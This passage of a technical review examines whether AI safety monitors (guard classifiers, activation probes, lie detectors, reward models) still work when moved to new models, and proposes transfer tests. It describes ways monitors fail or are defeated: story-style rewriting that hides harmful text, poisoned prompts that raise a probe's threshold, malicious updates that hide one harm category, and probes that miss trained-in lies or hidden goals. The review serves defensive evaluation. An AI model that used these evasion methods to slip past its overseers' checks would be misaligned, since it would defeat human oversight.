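Bakker and Louizos tested whether measuring how well two models' geometries agree could replace testing the moved probe, and found little support for it. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, the agreement between the anchors' distances had a correlation of only 0.146 with the moved probes' AUROC, and the uncertainty range included zero. Its correlation with the share of performance kept was 0.224 on BeaverTails and −0.015 on Toxic-chat.

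## Safety classifiers that read text

A guard model reads a conversation as text, so it doesn't depend on a language model's activation coordinates as a probe or steering vector does. A developer can attach it to any language model, even one whose activations are inaccessible. If two models give the same reply to the same prompt, the guard classifies both replies the same way. But a new model writes different replies, and a new product may use a different safety policy or format, so the guard may still receive text unlike anything in its training data.

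### How developers train a guard model

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design from Meta that many later guards resemble. The researchers took opening prompts from Anthropic's data on harmlessness and had one internal Llama model write the responses, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's red team, which normally looks for weaknesses in models, labelled every prompt and response as safe or unsafe and assigned each unsafe one to a category such as criminal planning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing.

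The guard's input contains the safety policy (a list of forbidden categories with descriptions), the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's prompt or the model's response. Its first output word is "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability it gives to "unsafe". For some training examples, the researchers deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so that the guard would learn to apply whatever policy it was given.

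On the held-out quarter, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses on AUPRC, a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts, it scored 0.626. Part of that gap may arise because AUPRC tends to be lower when unsafe examples are rarer. The paper reports response scores only for the held-out quarter, where the responses came from the same model as the training responses, so it gives no evidence about responses from any other model.

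### Calibration on ten models' responses

An operator may want to block text when the guard is confident and send doubtful cases to a person. This works only if the guard's confidence matches its accuracy. *Expected calibration error* measures the mismatch by sorting $N$ verdicts into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

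Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 (70%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this for nine guards on responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They split the results by which of ten models had written the response. These are the calibration errors for five of the guards, in percent:

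| Guard | Llama 2's responses | Solar's responses | Lowest of the ten | Highest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5 | 49.4 | 10.5 (Llama 2) | 49.4 (Solar) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4 | 31.0 | 17.1 (Qwen) | 36.5 (Koala) |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 40.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 (Solar) | 40.8 (Llama 2) |
| MD-Judge | 24.1 | 19.3 | 14.4 (Qwen) | 26.2 (Koala) |
| WildGuard | 17.0 | 15.5 | 9.2 (Qwen) | 37.3 (Koala) |

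Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on a single model's responses. Llama Guard was trained on Llama's responses and the Aegis guards on Mistral's, while WildGuard and two classifiers from the HarmBench project were trained on a wider mix. Averaged over the ten models, error was 19% to 20% for those last three and 25% to 32% for the Llama Guard and Aegis families. But the test responses came from HarmBench's own validation data, which favours its classifiers. Despite its wider training mix, WildGuard's error also varied by 28 points between models, more than either Aegis guard's did.

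Another explanation is that the jailbreaks succeeded at different rates on the ten models. If 10% of a model's responses were harmful, a guard that labeled every response safe with 95% confidence would be right 90% of the time, and its calibration error would be 5%. If half of another model's responses were harmful, the guard's error would be 45%, even if the two models wrote in the same style.

Llama Guard's results look rather like this, since it was best calibrated on Llama 2's responses but also had its lowest F1 there, at 44.4. Aegis-Guard Defensive shows the opposite pattern in the table. It is also stricter. Given a blank prompt and response, it puts the probability of "safe" at 29%, while Llama Guard puts it at 73%. A lenient guard looks well calibrated on a model that mostly refuses, while a strict one looks badly calibrated. Some of the range from 10.5% to 49.4% therefore probably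 reflects how often each model gave harmful responses, rather than how it writes.

The usual fix for poor calibration, *temperature scaling*, divides a guard's raw scores by a constant, which changes its confidence but not its classifications. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's constant using one small dataset and applied it to others. This lowered Llama Guard's average calibration error on four response datasets from 22.7% to 19.4%, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%.

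Nobody appears to have repeated the calibration measurements, split by response model, with newer guards. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* comes closest, but it measures how often verdicts change, not calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measures the calibration of newer guards, but splits the results by dataset rather than by response model. The average calibration error was 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B, and both ranged from about 3% on the easiest dataset to 27% on the hardest.

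### Writing style, prompts and settings

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether style alone affects safety classifiers. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them unsafe, in several styles. Human annotators gave the rewritten responses almost exactly the same labels as the originals. When the responses read like stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the unsafe ones, up from 12%. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but raised slightly more false alarms. Bullet points made almost no difference. WildGuard's increase amounts to only five of the 50 unsafe responses, but the larger increases show that style alone can make a classifier miss harmful text.

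Public benchmarks may hide this problem because many of them contain responses from older models. *ExpGuard* (2026) switched from a 7-billion-parameter model to a newer 24-billion-parameter one to write its training responses. The resulting guard did better on the project's own test of specialised domains but slightly worse on public benchmarks. The paper attributes the drop to a difference in style between the new training responses and the older text in those benchmarks. If so, choosing a guard by its benchmark score could favour one better suited to older models.

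A guard meant to classify responses may also be influenced by the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with safe prompts and with unsafe ones. The share of responses flagged was higher with the unsafe prompts, by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. The increase was close to zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses. Some of the changes may be reasonable, since the meaning of a reply can depend on the question. But a guard that flags safe responses because the prompt is unsafe will raise more false alarms when a developer moves it to a model that responds safely to harmful requests.

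The guard's settings also affect its results. Lek and colleagues report a calibration error of 28.8% for Qwen3Guard-0.6B on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while *UniGuard* reports 4.5% for the same guard on the same benchmark. Different settings may explain the gap, since Lek and colleagues used the guard's "strict" mode. When a general-purpose language model acts as the judge, the wording of its instructions is another setting. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge with 12 versions of its instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses it classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording alone. Anyone who reuses a guard needs to keep its template, mode and threshold along with its weights.

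### Unfamiliar datasets

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three recent guards on 13 public datasets, which cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract protected information, prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads), and harmless text.

| Guard | Accuracy | Unsafe inputs missed | Safe inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 10% |
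| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 49% | 6% |

These figures partly reflect testing the guards on attacks they weren't built to detect. A guard that looks for harmful content may treat an injected instruction to forward an email as harmless. The guards may also have seen some of the datasets in training. Faulkner and colleagues held each dataset out only from a second model, which predicted whether the guard's verdict was right.

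The best version of that second model, GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples from other datasets, was right 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the guard. Since a verdict is either safe or unsafe, calling it wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict, so GPT-5.4 was the better classifier on average. Using it this way requires running a much larger model on every input. With Qwen3Guard, the version that was best on average improved on the guard in only 6 of the 13 datasets. If verdicts were ranked by how likely they were to be right, an operator would still have had to set aside about half of them or more to bring the error rate down to 15%.

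Good results on public prompts may not carry over to new ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that one guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones, possibly because the public prompts had leaked into its training data.

### Unfamiliar policies

The policy a classifier has to enforce can change even when the text it reads does not. For example, a bank may forbid its chatbot to give tax advice, though no general safety policy treats such advice as harmful. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested guard models on custom policies like this. WildGuard's F1 was 0.832 on standard safety benchmarks but 0.604 on DynaGuardrail, which includes bans on tax and financial advice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no guard training, scored 0.746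 on DynaGuardrail.

WildGuard's training data can't be the whole reason. When Sreedhar and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on that data, it scored 0.871 on DynaGuardrail, close to the 0.874 scored by Aegis 2.0, another guard. Some guards can follow a new policy, but standard benchmarks can't be used to identify them, because WildGuard and Aegis 2.0 had nearly the same average on those benchmarks.

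*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter test, though for guards that judge images against a written policy. It pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases, and nearly every image is allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, credits a guard only if its verdict changes correctly when the policy does. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, with an accuracy of 51%, which is about what a guard that mostly ignored the policy would get.

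Song and colleagues trained their own guard on matched pairs in which one policy allows an image and another forbids it. Its Policy Shift Score was 72.1 overall. On 12 policies held out from training, the score was still 70.4, but accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9%. On the same policies, Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, had higher accuracy (78.3%) but a lower Policy Shift Score (55.9). Training on pairs evidently made the guard better at detecting a change of policy than at applying an unfamiliar one.

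### From chat text to agent traces

Developers increasingly want guards to check *agent traces*, the logs of an AI agent's messages, tool calls and results. A chat guard can read such a log, but the harm may lie in one tool call among many ordinary steps. On ATBench, a set of long agent traces, *UniGuard* reports F1 scores out of 100 of 7.3 for Llama Guard 3, 9.8 for Qwen3Guard-0.6B and 8.3 for the larger Qwen3Guard-4B. *ReasoningShield* (2025) compared moderation tools on reasoning and on final answers, and found that even a model's written reasoning can be unfamiliar enough to cause them problems.

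*UniGuard* used a language model to rewrite 1,000 public safety cases as conversations, agent traces and logs of several agents working together, then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-0.6B on all the versions. The training rewarded the guard for representing different versions of the same case similarly, and penalised confidence that didn't match its accuracy across versions. Its F1 on ATBench rose to 66.4 and its calibration error fell from 49.2% to 7.9%. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses, its F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average.

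Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, without the two special training terms, reached 46.7, so about two thirds of the improvement came from training the guard on the new formats. ATBench uses a different log format from the training traces, but the guard had already been trained on agent traces, so the result doesn't show that it could handle a completely new kind of input. F1 is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a guard that flags every trace scores 67 if half of them are unsafe.

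Specialised guards can also do poorly outside their specialty. PolicyGuard-4B, built to detect policy violations, scored 87.6 on a benchmark for that task but 7.1 on ATBench.

### Whether text classifiers are safer to reuse

For detecting harmful content in ordinary chat, a guard model is a better candidate for reuse than a classifier that reads activations. Replacing the language model doesn't change how the guard scores a given prompt, so an old threshold still flags the same prompts, unlike the probe threshold that failed after the Mistral-7B update. Old labelled prompts also remain a valid test of the guard, but responses have to come from the new model. People can label those responses without access to the model's internals.

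The guard's independence from the model is also its main limitation. The same denial of knowledge, like those in Liars' Bench, can be a lie from one model and honest from another, but a text guard has to give both the same score. More training data wouldn't help, because the difference isn't in the text. For the same reason, a text guard can't detect a hidden goal that has not yet affected anything the model writes. An agent's log can also leave out important facts, such as whether the files the agent is deleting are backed up.

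A guard also takes more compute than a probe, since it is usually a second language model that has to process every message. An operator could use both, with the probe detecting some of what the text doesn't show. But the two may make some of the same mistakes. Bakker and Louizos's safety probes, for example, learned from Llama Guard 3's labels, including the wrong ones.

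## Transfer tests to run before reuse

The builders' own tests missed most of the failures in these cases. The test that would have exposed a failure depends on what ties the artifact to its source model.

| What ties the artifact to its source | Cases | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Its target is one policy's chance of success | Graders that predict whether a model will finish a solution | Compare predicted and actual success rates for the target model |
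| Its data cover only what the source policy did | Rewards learned alongside an agent or from an expert; reward models fitted to other models' responses; guards trained on one model's replies | Train new policies on the frozen reward, or label the target model's own responses |
| Its weights refer to the source model's activation coordinates | Probes after fine-tuning; probes and steering vectors moved to another model | Run the frozen artifact on several targets, including one from another family |
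| Its threshold comes from the source model's scores | Probes after chat training | Re-measure false positives and recall at that threshold |
| Researchers staged the behaviour it detects or changes | Lie detectors built from instructed lies; steering vectors tested on multiple-choice questions | Test on behaviour that arises in a different way |

An artifact can have several of these ties at once. A lie-detecting probe usually has three, because its weights use one model's coordinates, its threshold comes from that model's scores, and its training examples are lies the model was instructed to tell. Passing a test for one tie is no evidence about the others. Cooney and colleagues' probes, for example, did badly on lies that models had been trained to tell, even when the probes were rebuilt for each model. Steering vectors have no threshold, but their strength was also tuned on the source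 model and needs the same kind of check.

### Ceilings and floors

A moved probe with an AUROC of 0.80 may be a good result or a bad one. It is disappointing if a probe built on the target model reaches 0.95, and trivial if a classifier that reads only the text of the prompts also reaches 0.80. A transfer test therefore needs a ceiling, normally the artifact rebuilt on the target model, and a floor, normally a control that lacks whatever the artifact is supposed to have learned. The result is then

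$$\text{share kept} = \frac{S_{\text{moved}} - S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{rebuilt}} - S_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Bakker and Louizos report this share with chance as the floor, but a stricter floor can change the verdict. If the moved probe scores 0.80 and the rebuilt one 0.90, the moved probe keeps 75% of the rebuilt probe's gain over chance (0.50), but only 50% of its gain over a text-only classifier that scores 0.70.

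The same calculation works for reward models. In Malik and colleagues' closest comparison, two Llama-based reward models produced only 6% and 27% of the improvement achieved with a reward model from the policy's own lineage.

A sensible minimum test for a grader that predicts success rates is whether it beats always predicting the model's average success rate. Park and colleagues' main grader had a Brier score of 0.241 (lower is better) on Llama-3.2-1B, which solves 22.6% of the problems. Always predicting 22.6% would have scored about 0.175 or lower. The reused grader therefore gave worse probabilities for that model than a constant would have, although it still ranked answers well.

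| Test | Ceiling | Floor or control |
|---|---|---|
| New agents on a frozen reward | Agents trained on the true reward | An agent that acts at random |
| A ready-made reward model with a new policy | A reward model rebuilt from the policy's own lineage | The policy before training |
| A frozen probe on a new model | A probe trained on that model | A text-only classifier |
| A moved steering vector | A vector rebuilt in the target model | Random vectors, tuned over the same layers and strengths |
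| An old threshold after an update | A threshold reset on the new model | The same model run again without an update |
| A detector on a new kind of behaviour | A detector trained on that behaviour | A classifier that sees only the topic or the text |

The ceiling also helps to diagnose a failed transfer. Maths probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B failed, but a probe trained on that model worked, so the remedy was to train a new one. On Llama's 1B model, even a probe trained there reached only 0.682 on general-knowledge questions, so retraining wouldn't have helped much.

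When testing whether a threshold transfers, a control run with the unchanged model measures noise. Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of graphics processor, and the probe's false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value, so the difference in hardware can't explain a rate that doubles.

### Relearning with several seeds

A relearning test needs to repeat both the reward learning and the training of agents on that reward, because chance affects both. McKinney and colleagues used 50 relearning runs per setting. Someone who receives one finished reward can repeat only the training of new agents. If the reward causes a share $p$ of those agents to fail, all $n$ test runs will succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. At the 95% confidence level, five successes in five runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and ten in ten with a rate of up to 26%.

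The new agents should train with the algorithm planned for the real training run, and for at least as long. The true score is worth recording throughout, because it can start to fall late in training, as it did in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' insulin task. If the reward is for a new environment, the test should also include the old one, to show whether the change of environment explains a failure.

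When no program can compute the true objective, people have to judge a sample of what the new agents do. The judges shouldn't see the learned reward's scores.

### Swapping policies across lineages

Malik and colleagues trained one policy with several reward models. That leaves open whether the Llama-based reward models were a poor match for the Tulu policy or were simply poor at training anything. Two policies and two reward models would settle it. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score of a policy from lineage $i$ after training with a reward model from lineage $j$. The average cost of a mismatch is

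$$m = \tfrac12\big[(S_{AA} - S_{AB}) + (S_{BB} - S_{BA})\big].$$

If reward model $A$ is better than reward model $B$ for every policy, its advantage raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels when the two are added. Malik and colleagues measured only the first difference, which was 4.6 to 5.9 points in the closest comparison. Training a Llama policy separately with each kind of reward model would give the second.

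A more useful grid would add a policy and a reward model from a third, unrelated family, since the two lineages in that experiment share a pretrained model. It should also separate tasks with checkable answers from chat quality, because existing results conflict between the two. The resulting nine combinations, with three seeds each, would take 27 training runs, which is a lot for one team. A team with only one policy in mind can run only that policy's row and choose the best reward model for it, but won't learn why that reward model is best.

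### A frozen probe on several targets

A transfer test of a probe has to keep everything the builder fixed, including the layer, the threshold and any rescaling of the activations. The target models should include an updated copy of the source model, another model from the same family and at least one from a different family. The operator should pick them before seeing any results and report the results for each model separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one model.

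AUROC alone isn't enough to test transfer, even setting aside whether the old threshold still works. Across the updates in Duan's study, the median probe for high-stakes situations lost 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

If deployment will change both the model and the data, the test should change both too. Bakker and Louizos's selected safety probes scored 0.836 on a new model when the training and test data both came from Toxic-chat, but 0.651 when the training data came from BeaverTails instead. A team with only the higher figure would have badly overestimated how well the probes would do on unfamiliar conversations.

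Substitutes that take less work than running the probe have performed poorly. Shire and Kim measured how similar the activations of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were, using a standard index where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. The index was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled. A general statistical test for any change in the harmless prompts' scores caught 97% of the damaging changes but also flagged almost half of the changes that did no damage.

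Prediction is more useful for deciding what to test first. When only 30% of the probes could be tested, testing those that Duan's predictor ranked as riskiest found up to 38 percentage points more of the serious failures than simpler selection methods did.

### Producing the behaviour in a different way

A detector's test set should include examples made by a method that wasn't used to make its training data. For lies, the obvious methods are instructing a model to lie, fine-tuning it on dishonest answers, and rewarding it on a task where lying improves its score. A builder can train the detector on examples from two of these methods, test it on examples from the third, and repeat until each method has been held out once.

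Cooney and colleagues' model organisms cover only part of this range, and the researchers think the organisms' behaviour probably still resembles prompted behaviour. Lying that emerged from another stage of training might look different inside the model and could be easier or harder to detect.

It also helps to prompt an ordinary model to show the same behaviour. If the detector fails on both the prompted and the trained version, as the Apollo probe did with the hidden belief about the user's gender, fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failure. Each organism takes a fair amount of work. Cooney and colleagues started with about 2,000 generated questions.

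### Deciding whether to keep a threshold

Suppose an operator has set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then fine-tunes the model. The operator runs 1,000 fresh harmless prompts through the new model, and the old probe flags 10. The rate looks unchanged, but a standard 95% interval for an observed share $\hat p$ out of $n$ is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

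which for $\hat p = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$ runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At a million harmless prompts a day, that is anywhere from 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms. The test rules out a disaster like the Mistral update, but it can't rule out a rate that has nearly doubled.

To tell a rate of $p_0 = 1\%$ from $p_1 = 2\%$, the operator has to choose two error rates. Say the test should wrongly report an increase at most 2.5% of the time, and should notice a true rate of 2% at least 90% of the time. The cut-off must then lie 1.96 standard errors above $p_0$ and 1.28 below $p_1$. Setting the two expressions for the cut-off equal and solving for $n$ gives

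$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.195 + 0.179}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}400.$$

This formula treats the count as normally distributed, which is slightly optimistic for such small counts. An exact calculation gives about 1,600 prompts, with 25 or more flags as the signal that the rate has risen. The operator will see at least that many flags about 2% of the time if the true rate is still 1%, and about 91% of the time if it is 2%.

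Stricter thresholds require more prompts. By the same formula, telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 14,000 prompts, while telling 5% from 10% takes about 260.

The operator can often do better by running the same prompts through both models. Suppose the probe flags 10 of 1,000 prompts on the old model and 20 on the new one, including the original 10. Ten verdicts have changed, all from unflagged to flagged. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that all ten would go the same way would be 0.2%. The prompts must not have been used to set the threshold, because it would then have been chosen to flag 1% of them on the old model.

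Which harmless prompts a test uses matters as much as how many. After Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim's probe flagged ordinary harmless prompts only 1.2 times as often as before, but it flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous 2.2 times as often. An operator whose users ask about killing Python processes should include such prompts in the test.

Suppose the probe flags 38 of 1,600 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the flag rate is 1.7% to 3.2%, so the operator has to reset the threshold on a separate set of harmless prompts and then measure the probe's recall at the new threshold. About 250 labelled harmful prompts are enough to measure a recall of around 80% to within 5 percentage points.

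Suppose the old probe caught 80% of these prompts before the update and catches 66% after the reset. A new probe trained on the updated model catches 78% at the same false-positive rate, and a text-only classifier catches 60%. The old probe keeps $(66-60)/(78-60)$, or a third, of the new probe's advantage over the text-only classifier, so the operator should switch to the new probe. If the old probe still caught 76%, keeping it would be reasonable.

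These checks assume that nobody has tampered with the prompts or the update. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 harmless prompts with the harmful ones that the probe scored highest. A 1% threshold allows ten of the 1,000 prompts to score above it. The planted prompts filled all ten places, so the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt. With the threshold reset this way, the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

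Shire and Kim also trained malicious updates to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of the three categories they tried, this worked in three of five attempts, cutting detection by at least 10 points while AUC and the scores on harmless prompts looked normal. Measuring recall separately for each category, with 47 to 99 secret labelled prompts per category, exposed all three successful attempts. They designed that check after seeing the attack and didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

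### When rebuilding is cheaper than testing

An operator could rebuild the artifact instead of running a transfer test. This is mostly reasonable for a probe that reads prompts. The text hasn't changed, so the old labels still apply, and rebuilding takes one pass of the labelled prompts through the new model and a few moments of fitting. Duan used at most 700 training examples per probe. But the new probe still needs a held-out test and a threshold, and the same test can score the old probe with almost no extra work.

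The case for rebuilding is weaker when the labels depend on what the target model writes. In Bakker and Louizos's safety test, only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' responses to BeaverTails were unsafe. At those rates, collecting 250 unsafe responses would require labelling about 5,000 to 25,000 responses. Rebuilding takes more labelling than testing alone because it needs unsafe examples for both training and testing. Someone who receives a probe without its training data may not be able to rebuild it.

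Recalibrating a grader of reasoning steps for a new model takes about 40 times as many continuations as checking it on that model.

Fitting a new reward model to existing preference data usually takes less compute than a set of reinforcement learning runs, which supports Malik and colleagues' advice to reuse the recipe. But a rebuilt reward model can also fail to train a policy well, and the only way to find out is to train one. In practice, the first real training run serves as the test, provided that the team scores the policy by something other than the reward it trained on and is willing to discard the run.

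### Targets that nobody can list in advance

A builder can't test an artifact on models that don't exist yet, and success on today's models is only moderately good evidence of success on tomorrow's, as the results for Bakker and Louizos's safety probes on models outside the original pool showed. Even if the targets were a random sample of future models, five successes out of five would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, by the formula for relearning runs. They aren't, because builders test on whatever open models are popular that year.

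The practical approach is to test each target model when it arrives. This is feasible for probes and guards because most of the work is running stored prompts. Testing on other models beforehand is still useful for choosing between artifacts, and Bakker and Louizos did this with their source probes.

Each transfer test of a reward requires training a policy, so restricting reuse makes more sense than testing every new use. A builder could publish the policies, algorithms and training lengths with which the reward has worked, so that users know it is untested outside those conditions.

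### Models that behave in new ways

The most serious objection to transfer tests is that a detector can pass on every available model and still miss a model that misbehaves in a way nobody has seen. Cooney and colleagues' results mostly support this objection. The Apollo probe did little better than chance on lies that models had been trained to tell, and testing it only on lies that models were instructed to tell would not have revealed this, however many models were used.

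Testing on behaviour from several sources makes such a surprise less likely but can't rule it out. A harder test is an adversarial game, which Cooney and colleagues recommend as a next step. One team trains models to lie in ways that the detector misses, and another team tries to catch them at an acceptable false-positive rate. Doing well in this game is better evidence than passing a fixed benchmark, but how much better depends on the attackers' skill and on whether they can show that their models really are lying.

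Failing a transfer test is a good reason not to reuse a detector. But even a detector that passes can't support a claim that a model has no hidden goal, because transfer tests don't measure how often it misses lies that nobody has collected.

### A precedent from medicine

Hospitals have already had to learn some of this from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American health-records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites gave a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's AUROC, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

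*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A systematic review later combined three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals in the studies cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

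Epic disputed the 2021 study, and part of the gap comes from a disagreement about labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define when sepsis began, which the researchers considered imprecise. Outside tests don't always find a large drop. For Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, the company reported 0.73 and outside studies averaged 0.70.

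The second version of the sepsis model is closer to the recipe approach, since each hospital system tunes it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. But each site still needed its own threshold. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital system validate the model locally.

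The sepsis model is an imperfect comparison for AI safety tools. A new hospital mostly changes the patients and how staff record data, which is closer to using a guard model on unfamiliar text than to using a probe on a model with different activation coordinates. Hospitals also eventually find out who had sepsis, while an operator may never learn which lies a probe missed. Even with that advantage, the outside test came three years after release, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

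### Retesting after an update

Researchers who have measured these failures recommend routine retesting. Duan recommends a retest by default after any fine-tuning, and quick spot checks after quantization. Shire and Kim advise operators to re-measure the false-positive rate after every update, as does *The Base Case*. These recommendations come from research papers and aren't binding, so an operator has to check separately what its own safety framework, contracts and regulators require.

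A rule requiring only a new AUC would have caught none of the threshold failures in Shire and Kim's 18 tests. A rule that fixed one false-positive rate for everybody could also mislead. In five of the 11 tests where the rate at least doubled or halved at a 1% threshold, it did neither at a 5% threshold. An operator therefore has to test at the threshold it uses, on prompts like the ones its users send.
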